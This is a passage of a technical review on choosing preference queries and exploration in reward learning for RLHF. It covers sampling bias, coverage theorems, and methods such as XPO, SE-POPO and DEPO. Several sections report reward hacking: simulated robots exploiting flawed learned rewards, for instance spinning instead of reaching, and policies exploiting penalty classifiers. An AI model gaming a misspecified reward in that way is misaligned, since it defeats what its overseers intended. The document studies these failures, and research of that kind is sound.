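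The simulated labels were fairly noisy, however. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their judge would label the same query the same way twice only about 62% of the time, which corresponds to a typical preference probability of about 0.75. Selection achieved its tenfold saving despite this noise, so random errors alone would not necessarily remove the benefit. It is less certain whether a single reward function can capture people's preferences as well as it captures the simulated judge's.

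The direct evidence from human labellers that better queries help comes from simulated robots and games. Hu and colleagues' test with 100 hand-labelled pairs, for example, compared performance with the same number of labels and did not measure how many labels people would save. A human test on language models would be feasible at the scale of the 2026 experiment. At a minute per comparison, judging 20,000 selected pairs and 20,000 random pairs from the current policy would take about 670 hours.

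## What goes wrong when the comparisons leave regions out?

Saving labels means leaving most behaviour unlabelled, so the reward model has to extrapolate to it. When the model overrates a behaviour, the agent learns to produce it, as the robot that waved its arm did, and people can then correct the score with new labels. But the agent learns to avoid behaviour that the model underrates, so that error can last however long the labelling continues.

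### How the best response disappears

Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a prompt. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each, and C a probability of 0.01. C is the best response, with a true reward of 2, but after the first labels the reward model estimates rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Retraining multiplies each starting probability by exp(η × estimate), where η is 1/β and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Each query shows two responses from the retrained policy. For simplicity, the estimates stay fixed for all 500 queries in the table.

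| η | Probability of C | Expected appearances in 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0000009 | 0.0009 |

At η = 1, two appearances might be enough to start a recovery. C would usually face A, and if A's estimate is right, the judge would prefer C 73% of the time. Each win would raise C's estimate, and C would appear more often after retraining, so holding the estimates fixed exaggerates the problem here. But C still has a 14% chance of never appearing. At η = 5, C would appear about once in 550,000 queries on average, so its score could recover only through labels on other responses that share its features.

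A bad response that also starts at a probability of 0.01 but has an estimate of 3 rises to 10% at η = 1 and 99.8% at η = 5, so the judge will almost certainly see it. Weakening the KL penalty therefore means the judge sees overrated responses sooner and underrated ones even less often.

### Sampling bias in active learning

The same problem arises in active learning more generally, where a program chooses which examples people label. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe a case in which even unlimited labels do not help. A program has to separate negative points on a line from positive ones with a single threshold. From left to right, the points form four groups:

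- 45% of the points, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half
- 45%, all positive

The best threshold is just to the left of the second group, and misclassifies only 2.5% of the points. But a small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups. The program then puts its first threshold about halfway between them, in the third group, and queries the point nearest to it. All its later queries fall in the third group too. It settles on a threshold there with an error of 5%, because it wrongly classifies the whole second group as negative. It never queries that group, because the points there are too far from the threshold to count as uncertain.

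The labelled points no longer represent the population, and the usual correction is to give more weight to examples that the program was unlikely to select. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive such importance weights for a program that picks examples one at a time from a fixed pool. If the pool has N examples, the program labels M of them, and it selected the m-th with probability q, the weight of that example is

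1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

With purely random selection, every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than M, an example that the program was four times as likely to pick as a random draw gets a weight of about 1/4. With these weights, a fixed model's weighted average loss equals, on average, its loss over the population.

The correction fails for examples with a selection probability of zero, because there are never any labels for them to weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then omits exactly those examples' share of the loss. Suppose the program can never select the 20 of 1,000 pairs that include response C, and the reward model's average loss on those pairs is 1.5. The estimated loss is then too low by 20/1,000 × 1.5 = 0.03.

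Tiny probabilities are almost as bad. At η = 5, a label on C would need a weight of about 11,000 to represent the reference policy, and 500 queries are very unlikely to produce such a label. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) likewise warns that reweighting old data can be inefficient if the policy that collected it rarely explored an essential region, and proposes adding a few strategically chosen labels.

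Disagreement sampling usually takes the highest-scoring pair, so every other pair has zero probability of being chosen at that step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a pair at random a fraction ε of the time. This limits each weight to about 1/ε, which is 10 if a tenth of the choices are random.

In their experiments, the weights improved linear regression, but neural networks with about 80,000 parameters performed the same or slightly worse with them. A neural network usually fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Active selection tends to pick hard examples, which raises the training loss, so the two biases partly cancel. This suggests that weights are more useful for testing a neural reward model than for training it.

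### When a reward model passes its test and still fails

The reward model's accuracy on the selected pairs can understate or overstate its accuracy overall. Selecting hard pairs makes the model seem less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs, as Farquhar and colleagues found for image classifiers. Selecting pairs from the policy's own behaviour can make the model seem more accurate than it is, because those pairs leave out behaviour that the policy avoids.

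Even a test on random pairs can miss an important error. Under the reference policy in the chatbot example, only 2% of random pairs compare C with another response, so a reward model can get all of these wrong and still order the other 98% correctly. On pairs from the policy trained with η = 5, the error would be almost impossible to detect.

Tien, He and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). To generate varied behaviour, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. A scripted judge compared every pair among 324 attempts, giving 52,326 labels. The test pairs came from 60 other attempts generated in the same way. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three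 runs each.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster movement went with slightly higher reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward was 45 for this policy and 3 for the successful policy, so the fault was in the reward model, not in the policy training.

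Researchers call this causal confusion, because the reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Increasing the labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. The extra labels came from more attempts, but all were noisy versions of the same expert policy. On a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets did produce a roughly correct ranking of the policies. This is a reason for caution about label savings on walking and running benchmarks, where the reward is often similarly simple.

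Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour but further from it on the behaviour that the trained policy produced. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in their experiments, so the benefit of size probably depends on whether the data can be used to distinguish the real cause from what accompanies it.

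No choice of queries can make up for an input the reward model lacks. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

They also tested whether new queries would correct the reward model. In each of 50 rounds, the judge compared ten new attempts with each other and with the original ones, and training continued from the existing reward model and policy. The test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Showing the judge overrated behaviour therefore does not always correct the reward model immediately. The many old labels may have outweighed the new ones. Continuing from a flawed policy may also have contributed, since it was the least reliable option in Wolf and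 colleagues' language-model experiments. The test was preliminary and does not separate these explanations.

### Does choosing uncertain pairs break false correlations?

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this on six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and the reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere.

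Selecting pairs by information gain often did no better than ordinary preference learning. On an empty grid, the average return over five runs was 7.3 with information gain and 12.9 without it. With lava in the way, the averages were 13.3 and 8.7, respectively. Returns varied widely between runs because some learned the intended goal and others the false one. Selecting pairs to rule out as many reward functions as possible gave similarly inconsistent results. When all the plausible reward models share the false correlation, their predictions won't differ in a way that reveals it.

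Chen and colleagues did better with IMPEC, which also uses information gain but inserts each selected attempt into a ranked list. An attempt's position in the list implies a preference between it and every other attempt there. Ranking 20 attempts takes at most 69 answers if none are wrong, and gives 190 ordered pairs. IMPEC averaged 18.1 on the empty grid and 17.7 with lava, though the statistical evidence for its advantage was not strong. A wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and produce several wrong labels.

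In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube was always the same colour, so the comparisons couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for picking up the cube and from 100% to 83% for placing it. The accuracy of a model that learned from images fell from 83% to 17% for picking up the cube. Using 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 200 brought only marginal gains for the standard methods, because every new pair contained the same ambiguity.

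Language models can learn false rules in the same way. In an experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In its training data, the four matching foods always came from one category, such as fruit. The model apparently learned to choose whatever was outside that category, and its accuracy on other categories was often close to the 20% expected from guessing. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes length and style as similar false cues in chatbot responses.

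### What coverage guarantees

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse how much of the response space a fixed set of labels has to cover. Their measure is the largest value of

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where the labelled responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some limit for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

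They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee good performance. Suppose the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. DPO's implicit reward can be almost right for both while the policy gives some probability to the third. In their construction, the implicit reward is too low by a small amount δ for both known responses, and the third gets a probability of

1 − exp(−δ/β).

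If β is 0.1, an error of just 0.01 gives this unseen response a probability of 9.5%. The KL divergence is then infinite, and so is the loss under the regularised objective. This is a problem even if the response isn't bad, because no label gives any evidence about its quality.

Local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, provided that the model's scores are bounded. Training samples new responses from the policy and directly penalises any departure from the reference policy, so if no score is larger than R in absolute value, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The policy's shortfall is of the order of C × √ε, where C is the local coverage ratio and ε is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses.

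However, a limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage ratio. In the chatbot example, a policy that always gives the 1% response has a coverage ratio of 100, but its KL divergence is only 4.6 nats, well within the 20 nats that the bound allows when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The reward model's error of 3 on that response adds only 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to the average squared error, even though that response is the best one available.

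Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated from fresh responses that need no labels. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It helps keep the policy near responses that the labels cover, but it doesn't help the policy find good responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

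### One unlucky label

Sparse data can cause both kinds of error through chance alone. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two types of reward hacking in language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In Type I, a poor response that appears in very few comparisons wins by luck, so training makes it too likely. In Type II, a good response that appears in very few loses by luck, so training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

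They prove that DPO and several related methods can suffer from both problems, using examples with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 10%, the trained policy falls short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 in the Type I example and more than 0.1 in the Type II example. The 10% comes from multiplying two probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of its comparisons, and a response expected to appear once in the data has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once.

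The proofs hold for any dataset size above a minimum of two or three labels, so even a large dataset can contain responses rare enough to cause the problem. They also cover methods that penalise distance from the initial model, because the policy can stay close to that model while relying on a single label.

Continued labelling would tend to correct a Type I error but leave a Type II error in place. The 1% response in the chatbot example could have got its low score from one unlucky label.

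### Random queries

Choosing some queries at random can reveal underrated behaviour, but how well this works depends on where the random behaviour comes from. The table shows how many times C is expected to appear in 500 queries under the earlier policy with η = 5, again with fixed estimates.

| Source of the responses | Expected appearances of C |
|---|---|
| Current policy only | 0.001 |
| 10% of queries from the reference policy | 1 |
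| One response in every query from the reference policy | 5 |
| 10% of queries with A, B and C equally likely | 33 |

The random pairs that worked so well for Oh and colleagues came from the current policy, as in the first row, so they would not solve this problem. Oh and colleagues attribute their result partly to the variety of responses that such a policy already gives. The result still suggests that replacing some actively selected queries with random ones would do little harm on similar models.

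The share of comparisons chosen at random should draw on a broad range of behaviour, not just old behaviour, because random clips from the replay buffer hurt performance in Hu and colleagues' robot experiments.

A program rarely has a list of every kind of behaviour, but it can group similar examples. Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to cluster the unlabelled data, then label random examples from each cluster. The method samples more from large clusters with uncertain or mixed labels, and moves on from a cluster once the labels sampled from it show that nearly all its members belong to the same class. This would reveal the overlooked 5% of points in their example. If m clusters separate the classes almost perfectly, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to m.

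The method can still use labels badly. If two clusters are the same size, but one has 5% of its labels in the minority class and the other has 50%, the program requests about ten times as many labels from the second. It does this even if the second cluster's classes can't be separated and the first cluster would be easy to improve. Noise in the judges' answers could cause the same problem in comparisons of behaviour.

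### Diverse starting data and reasons

Diverse data at the start can prevent a false correlation from forming. For the robot with two cubes, the data would include pairs in which the larger cube is blue as well as pairs in which it is red. A few exceptions may not be enough. In three of Chen and colleagues' tasks, about 10% of training environments did not follow the false pattern, and most learning methods still did poorly.

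Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, propose keeping some diverse data throughout training. Half the responses come from the current policy, and half from a distribution fixed in advance so that the labels give information about every direction in feature space. That distribution doesn't depend on the reward estimates, so a low score for C can't remove C's features from the data.

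Two rounds of DPO are provably enough under this scheme if the reward is linear in known features. The scheme would be harder to apply to a chatbot because it requires a calculation over the possible responses to every prompt. A rougher alternative is to collect responses from many different models, as Melikidze and colleagues did for a different purpose.

People can also explain their choices. Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the reward model to base its predictions on features that match the reason. When trained on two tasks with opposite colours, the model reached 82% accuracy on picking up the cube after the colours were swapped, compared with 60% for a similar model trained without reasons. With 2,000 comparisons per task, it reached 91%.

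With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the result was still 78%, which matters if explaining a choice takes much longer than making it. A program generated all the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works when explanations are vague or mistaken. Asking for reasons is promising when the available behaviour can't separate two possible causes, because more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

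### Pessimism about poorly covered behaviour

A pessimistic method protects the final policy from overrated behaviour by lowering the reward for behaviour with few labels, or otherwise limiting how much the policy relies on it. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, gives more influence to responses that the data cover well. It also gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels until they stop changing the model, which protects good responses that the initial model already favoured. POWER-DL scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0.

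The penalty itself can introduce errors. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the labelled behaviour from the policy's, and used it, without updating it during training, to penalise behaviour that the labels did not cover. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance became even worse, apparently because the robot learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward model.

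Pessimism is also the wrong rule for choosing queries because it keeps the judge from seeing doubtful responses such as C, as do the cautious ensemble scores of Coste and colleagues. Staying close to the initial model won't help much either, since that model gives C a probability of only 1%. It is sensible to be cautious when training the policy that people will use, but to choose some of the queries from poorly covered behaviour.

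### A separate random test set

A program should set some labels aside for testing and never train on them. Farquhar and colleagues' weights can correct for uneven selection of the test set, as long as every pair had some chance of selection and the program recorded the probabilities. A plain random sample is simpler because it needs no weights.

The sample has to come from the right distribution. Of 200 random pairs from the reference policy, only about four would compare C with another response. If A, B and C were equally likely, about 89 would. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of behaviour would then expose the error, while a single average over the reference policy's responses would mostly hide it.

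Detecting overrated behaviour requires a different test, in which the judge compares the trained policy's attempts with those of the starting policy or a skilled person. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the learned reward gave a much higher score to the spinning robot than to one that usually reached the target. A few dozen human comparisons between the two would have revealed the mistake, although the reward model had passed its test on 1,770 ordinary pairs. If the program later trains on those comparisons, it will need new ones to test the next policy.

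## When is following the current reward model provably enough?

Greedy sampling follows the current reward estimate with no bonus for uncertainty. It is easy to run but can leave an underrated response such as C unlabelled almost indefinitely. Theorists have proved that it learns a nearly optimal policy with few mistakes in some settings but can learn nothing for exponentially many rounds in others. The outcome depends mainly on how far the best policy is from the starting one and how large the gaps in reward are.

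### Regret and KL-regularised regret

Regret here means cumulative regret, the total reward lost during learning. If the learner uses policy π_t in round t, and J(π) is again the expected reward of policy π, then

regret after T rounds = Σ [J(best policy) − J(π_t)],

with the sum running over all T rounds. If this total grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, regret that grows as √T brings the average down to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, and regret that grows as log T does so after about 650.

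KL-regularised regret uses the objective from policy training instead,

J_η(π) = average reward − KL(π, π_ref)/η,

where η is again 1/β, and compares each policy with the one that maximises this objective. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response with reward 1 half the time and a bad response with reward 0 the other half, and η is 1.

| Policy | Good responses | Ordinary regret per round | KL-regularised regret per round |
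|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Best regularised policy | 73% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Always the good response | 100% | 0 | 0.31 |

Always giving the good response is worse than not training at all by the regularised measure, because it moves too far from the reference policy. A small KL-regularised regret therefore means that the learner is close to the best compromise between earning reward and staying near the reference policy, which may still include many bad responses. With η = 10, this compromise gives the good response 99.995% of the time, and the two measures nearly agree.

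### The greedy-sampling theorem

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a guarantee for a simple loop that starts from the reference policy:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and ask the judge which is better.
2. From a fixed set of candidate reward functions, choose the one that best predicts all the labels so far.
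3. In the next round, use the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward function.

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the KL-regularised regret after T rounds is then at most of the order of

exp(η) × d × log(NT/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a new pair can reveal a disagreement between reward functions that agreed on the earlier pairs. If rewards depend on a few known features, d is small, because labels on some responses constrain the scores of others. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, d can be as large as the number of possible responses, which makes the bound useless for a chatbot.

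Regret grows only logarithmically because the loss in one round is at most η times the average squared error of the estimated reward. In the two-response example, misjudging the reward gap by 0.1 adds about 0.001 to the regret, and misjudging it by 0.2 adds about four times as much. The squared error after t labels is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the bound on total regret grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Without the KL penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from the best response to another, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √T in general.

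Earlier algorithms achieved logarithmic regret through optimism. Greedy sampling avoids computing a bonus, but its bound includes the extra factor exp(η). Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for judges whose preferences do not come from any reward function, such as judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best earlier result for such judges implied regret on the order of √T.

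### How far the policy can move

The factor exp(η) follows from the formula for the best regularised policy. Dividing that policy's probability for a response by the reference policy's probability gives

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(η r) over the reference policy's responses. If every estimated reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and exp(η). So does Z(x), because it is an average of such numbers. The ratio is therefore at least exp(−η) and at most exp(η).

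Every response that the reference policy can give keeps a nonzero probability, whatever the reward estimate. A reward model's average squared error on the responses of any policy in the loop is at most exp(η) times its average squared error on the reference policy's responses.

The next table shows how quickly this limit loosens. The third column assumes that one response has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The last column uses a companion theorem, with explicit constants, for a fixed set of labels. It assumes 1,000 candidate reward functions and pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy. The target is a final shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

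| η | exp(η) | Highest share that a 1% response can reach | Labels that guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 12,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 180 million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 8 trillion |

The guarantee is strongest when training hardly changes the policy. At η = 1, even the untrained reference policy has a KL-regularised shortfall of at most 0.125, so training can reduce it only slightly. At η = 10, training can make a rare response the usual one, but the bound is far too loose to be used for setting a labelling budget.

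The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 is also restrictive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. If the best response wins 98% of the time, the rewards span about 4 units and the factor becomes exp(4η), which is about 55 at η = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 10.

In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. These settings fall in the range where the theorem predicts that leaving out the bonus does little harm.

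Neither theorem shows that greedy sampling needs fewer labels than random pairs from the reference policy. In both cases, the number of labels that guarantees a shortfall of ε is proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The savings in experiments must come from something these bounds do not measure, such as the larger share of useful comparisons once the policy has improved.

### When only the top response matters

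KL-regularised regret penalises errors in the probability of every response, including ones nobody would choose. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) instead measures the reward lost by taking the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. Kang calls this temperature-zero regret, after the setting that removes randomness from a model's choice.

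In Kang's version of the loop, both responses in each pair come from the current policy. The expected total of temperature-zero regret then stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, while the known bound on KL-regularised regret grows with log T. The reward model can consistently rank the right response first while the policy's probabilities are still changing.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The true reward function must belong to the class that the program fits, and the class must be compact, which roughly means that for any chosen accuracy, a finite set of functions can approximate every function in the class. Every function in the class must also have a best response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

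Under these assumptions, a fitted reward function either chooses the right responses or loses at least a fixed amount of reward on average. A function that chooses wrongly also predicts the labels worse than the true function by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a function still fits best after t labels therefore falls exponentially with t, so the total expected loss is finite.

That total can still be huge. If rewards stay within 1 unit of their average under the reference policy, the bound grows roughly as exp(8η). Even with η = 1 and a generous gap of 0.1 in prediction loss between right and wrong reward functions, the bound on total loss is hundreds of millions of times the largest reward gap. But in Kang's simulation, the loss per round was close to zero well before 100 labels for η of 1, 2 and 3.

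The simulation was a favourable case because the reference policy gave each of six responses with equal probability, which meant the judge was likely to see all of them early. Kang also searched for a problem in which the best response always won by at least 0.2, and used the 47th candidate, whose smallest margin was 0.27. The fitted class did not meet the margin condition, because it included a reward function that scores every response equally.

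For a chatbot, a clear margin is implausible if each wording counts as a separate response, because two phrasings of the same correct answer may be equally good. The theorem then doesn't apply, but this does little practical harm, since choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses barely lowers quality.

Kang proves that with labels on random pairs from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the rate has no penalty for large η. Under these assumptions, too, greedy sampling is enough but has no proven advantage over labelling the starting model's responses.

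### A case where passive training fails

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) begin their case for deliberate exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with a very small example. They consider online DPO, which repeatedly labels two responses from the current policy and retrains on all the labels. They call this passive exploration because any variety comes only from the policy's randomness.

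The example has two responses, with rewards of 1 and ½. The reference policy gives the better one with probability

ε = exp(−1/(8β)).

Moving all the probability to the better response adds a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8 but raises the reward by almost ½. This increases the regularised objective, even though the reference policy almost never gives that response.

Both responses in the first query come from the reference policy, so the judge probably sees the worse response twice. The label then carries no information. Every policy fits it equally well, and training may leave the policy where it was. This can continue for

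T = 1/(2ε) = ½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds with a probability of about 37%. Throughout that time, the policy falls short of the best regularised policy by at least 1/8.

The formula gives 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02, and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The failure is therefore serious only when the KL penalty is weak enough for an initially extremely rare response to become common.

The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues can get stuck on the same example. While the current policy equals the reference policy, the algorithm in effect draws both responses from the reference policy. Unless it happens to break ties in favour of the better policy, its regret is at least of order exp(η/8). Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor exp(η) in their bound is necessary. This example suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid exponential growth in η, although the exponent may be smaller than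 in their bound.

### A bonus for moving away from the reference policy

Xie and colleagues propose a method called XPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss. It again pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The extra term is

α × Σ log π(reference response | prompt),

summed over the earlier queries. Training minimises the loss, so this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives and leaves more for the others.

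In the two-response example, the label on a pair of identical responses fits both candidate policies equally well. The extra term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that gives the worse response less often, so XPO finds the better policy after one query. In larger problems, the term can also raise the probability of bad responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but the judge will then see those responses and the labels will lower their scores.

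Lowering the policy's probability for the reference responses is a form of optimism. In the DPO formula for the implicit reward, the constant for each prompt x is V(x), the highest value the regularised objective can reach. If the labels fix the differences in reward between responses, lowering this probability amounts to assuming a higher V(x). The policy then behaves as if there are better responses than those seen so far.

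With high probability, the shortfall of XPO's best policy after T labels is at most of the order of

(V_max + R_max) × exp(2R_max) × √(C log N / T),

apart from logarithms of T. Here R_max is the range of possible rewards, V_max limits the size of the implicit rewards, N is the number of candidate policies, and C is the coverability. To find C, choose one distribution of responses that represents all the candidate policies as well as possible, then take the largest ratio between a candidate's probability for a response and the distribution's. With two responses, C is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. The bound therefore avoids the factor exp(1/β).

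The theorem bounds the number of labels needed, but not the computing time. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

In a small test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO averaged 59.6 on a set of academic benchmarks, close to the 59.9 of a model trained on four times as much data. But this test did not use the version of XPO that the theorem covers, because both responses in each pair came from the current policy and the exploration term was zero in the last of the three rounds. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses this way can explore too little when β is small.

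### Large gaps in reward

Pairing the current policy with the reference policy causes another problem once the current policy is much better. Suppose two responses have rewards 6 and 7 units above a typical reference response. They beat it 99.75% and 99.91% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 73% of the time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor exp(R_max) to this effect. An error in a predicted preference corresponds to an error in the reward gap that is about 1/[p(1 − p)] times as large, and this factor grows exponentially with the gap. Their method, SE-POPO, keeps the gap small by replacing the opponent in stages:

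1. Use the reference policy as the opponent.
2. In each round, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and retrain the current policy on all the labels of that stage.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, make the resulting policy the new opponent.
4. Repeat for about R_max stages.

As long as the opponent is much worse than the best policy, each stage produces a policy that improves on the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward. After about R_max stages, the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be informative.

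SE-POPO also changes the exploration bonus from the predicted reward, which earlier methods used, to the predicted probability that the policy beats the opponent. A reward function that puts a response 100 units ahead of the opponent's therefore gets almost no more bonus than one that puts it 10 units ahead, since both predict a near-certain win.

The number of labels that guarantees a shortfall of ε is of the order of

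d × R_max⁷ × log N / ε²,

where N is now the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. The next table compares the growth of this bound with that of XPO's bound, where the number of labels is proportional to exp(4R_max). It leaves out all other factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

| Reward range | Chance that the best response beats the worst | exp(4R_max) | R_max⁷ |
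|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3,000 | 128 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The seventh-power dependence is still steep, and the theorem assumes that β shrinks as the number of labels grows and that the best policy has limited KL divergence from the reference policy. Its main practical lesson is that it matters which answer a good attempt is compared with. A question with one correct answer has a wide reward gap, so comparing two good attempts is usually more informative than comparing a good attempt with the starting model's answer.

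An experiment with repeated rounds of DPO supports this. Chen and colleagues drew either both responses in each pair from the latest policy, or one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. After the second round, both resulting policies beat the starting model about 87% of the time. After the third, the win rate was 91.2% with two current responses and 89.4% with one from the starting model, and the gap in average reward was much larger. The policy trained on comparisons with the starting model learned to beat it reliably and then improved little.

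This qualifies the earlier advice to take one response in every pair from the reference policy. Such pairs let people keep seeing responses that the reward model underrates, but they become less informative as the policy improves. A program could use them for a fixed share of its queries and use the rest to compare responses from the current policy with each other.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

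XPO and SE-POPO encourage the policy to move away from familiar responses, but their bonuses do not measure which kinds of response the judge has already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy may therefore abandon a promising kind of response after only a few unfavourable labels. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus that is larger for comparisons unlike those in the labelled data.

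DEPO represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's internal activations, compressed to 512 numbers. If ψ is the difference between these numbers for two responses, the uncertainty bonus is

b = c × √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where c sets its size and V comes from the past comparisons in the same way as in the optimistic bonus for linear rewards. DEPO adds b to the estimated reward gap before converting the gap into a predicted preference, and then trains the policy partly to raise that preference.

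The table shows results after three rounds of each method. The first two columns are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model judged the responses to held-out prompts, and AlpacaEval 2 used a different judge. The coding columns are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose preference labels depended on how many tests each program passed.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy coding | Medium coding | Hard coding |
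|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO, the core of SE-POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO scored highest in every column, but mostly by a few points. On held-out prompts, its lead over POPO was less than twice the reported uncertainty of either result. DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly. The experiments do not measure how many labels the other methods would need to match it, and no people labelled the responses.

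The theoretical advantage is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues measure how well the comparisons cover the feature space by γ, the average squared size of ψ in its least-covered direction. With d features, the exploration part of their regret bound grows as d√T in general and as √(dT/γ) when coverage is good. But they assume that ψ has length at most 1, so its average squared sizes in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and γ can't exceed 1/d. √(dT/γ) is therefore at least d√T, so good coverage brings no improvement beyond constants and logarithmic factors. Even with good coverage, the bound grows exponentially with the reward scale.

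The practical version also departs from the theory by calculating the bonus only for pairs the judge has already compared, which saves computation. It therefore cannot directly reward a response that has never appeared.

### Exploring before anyone gives a label

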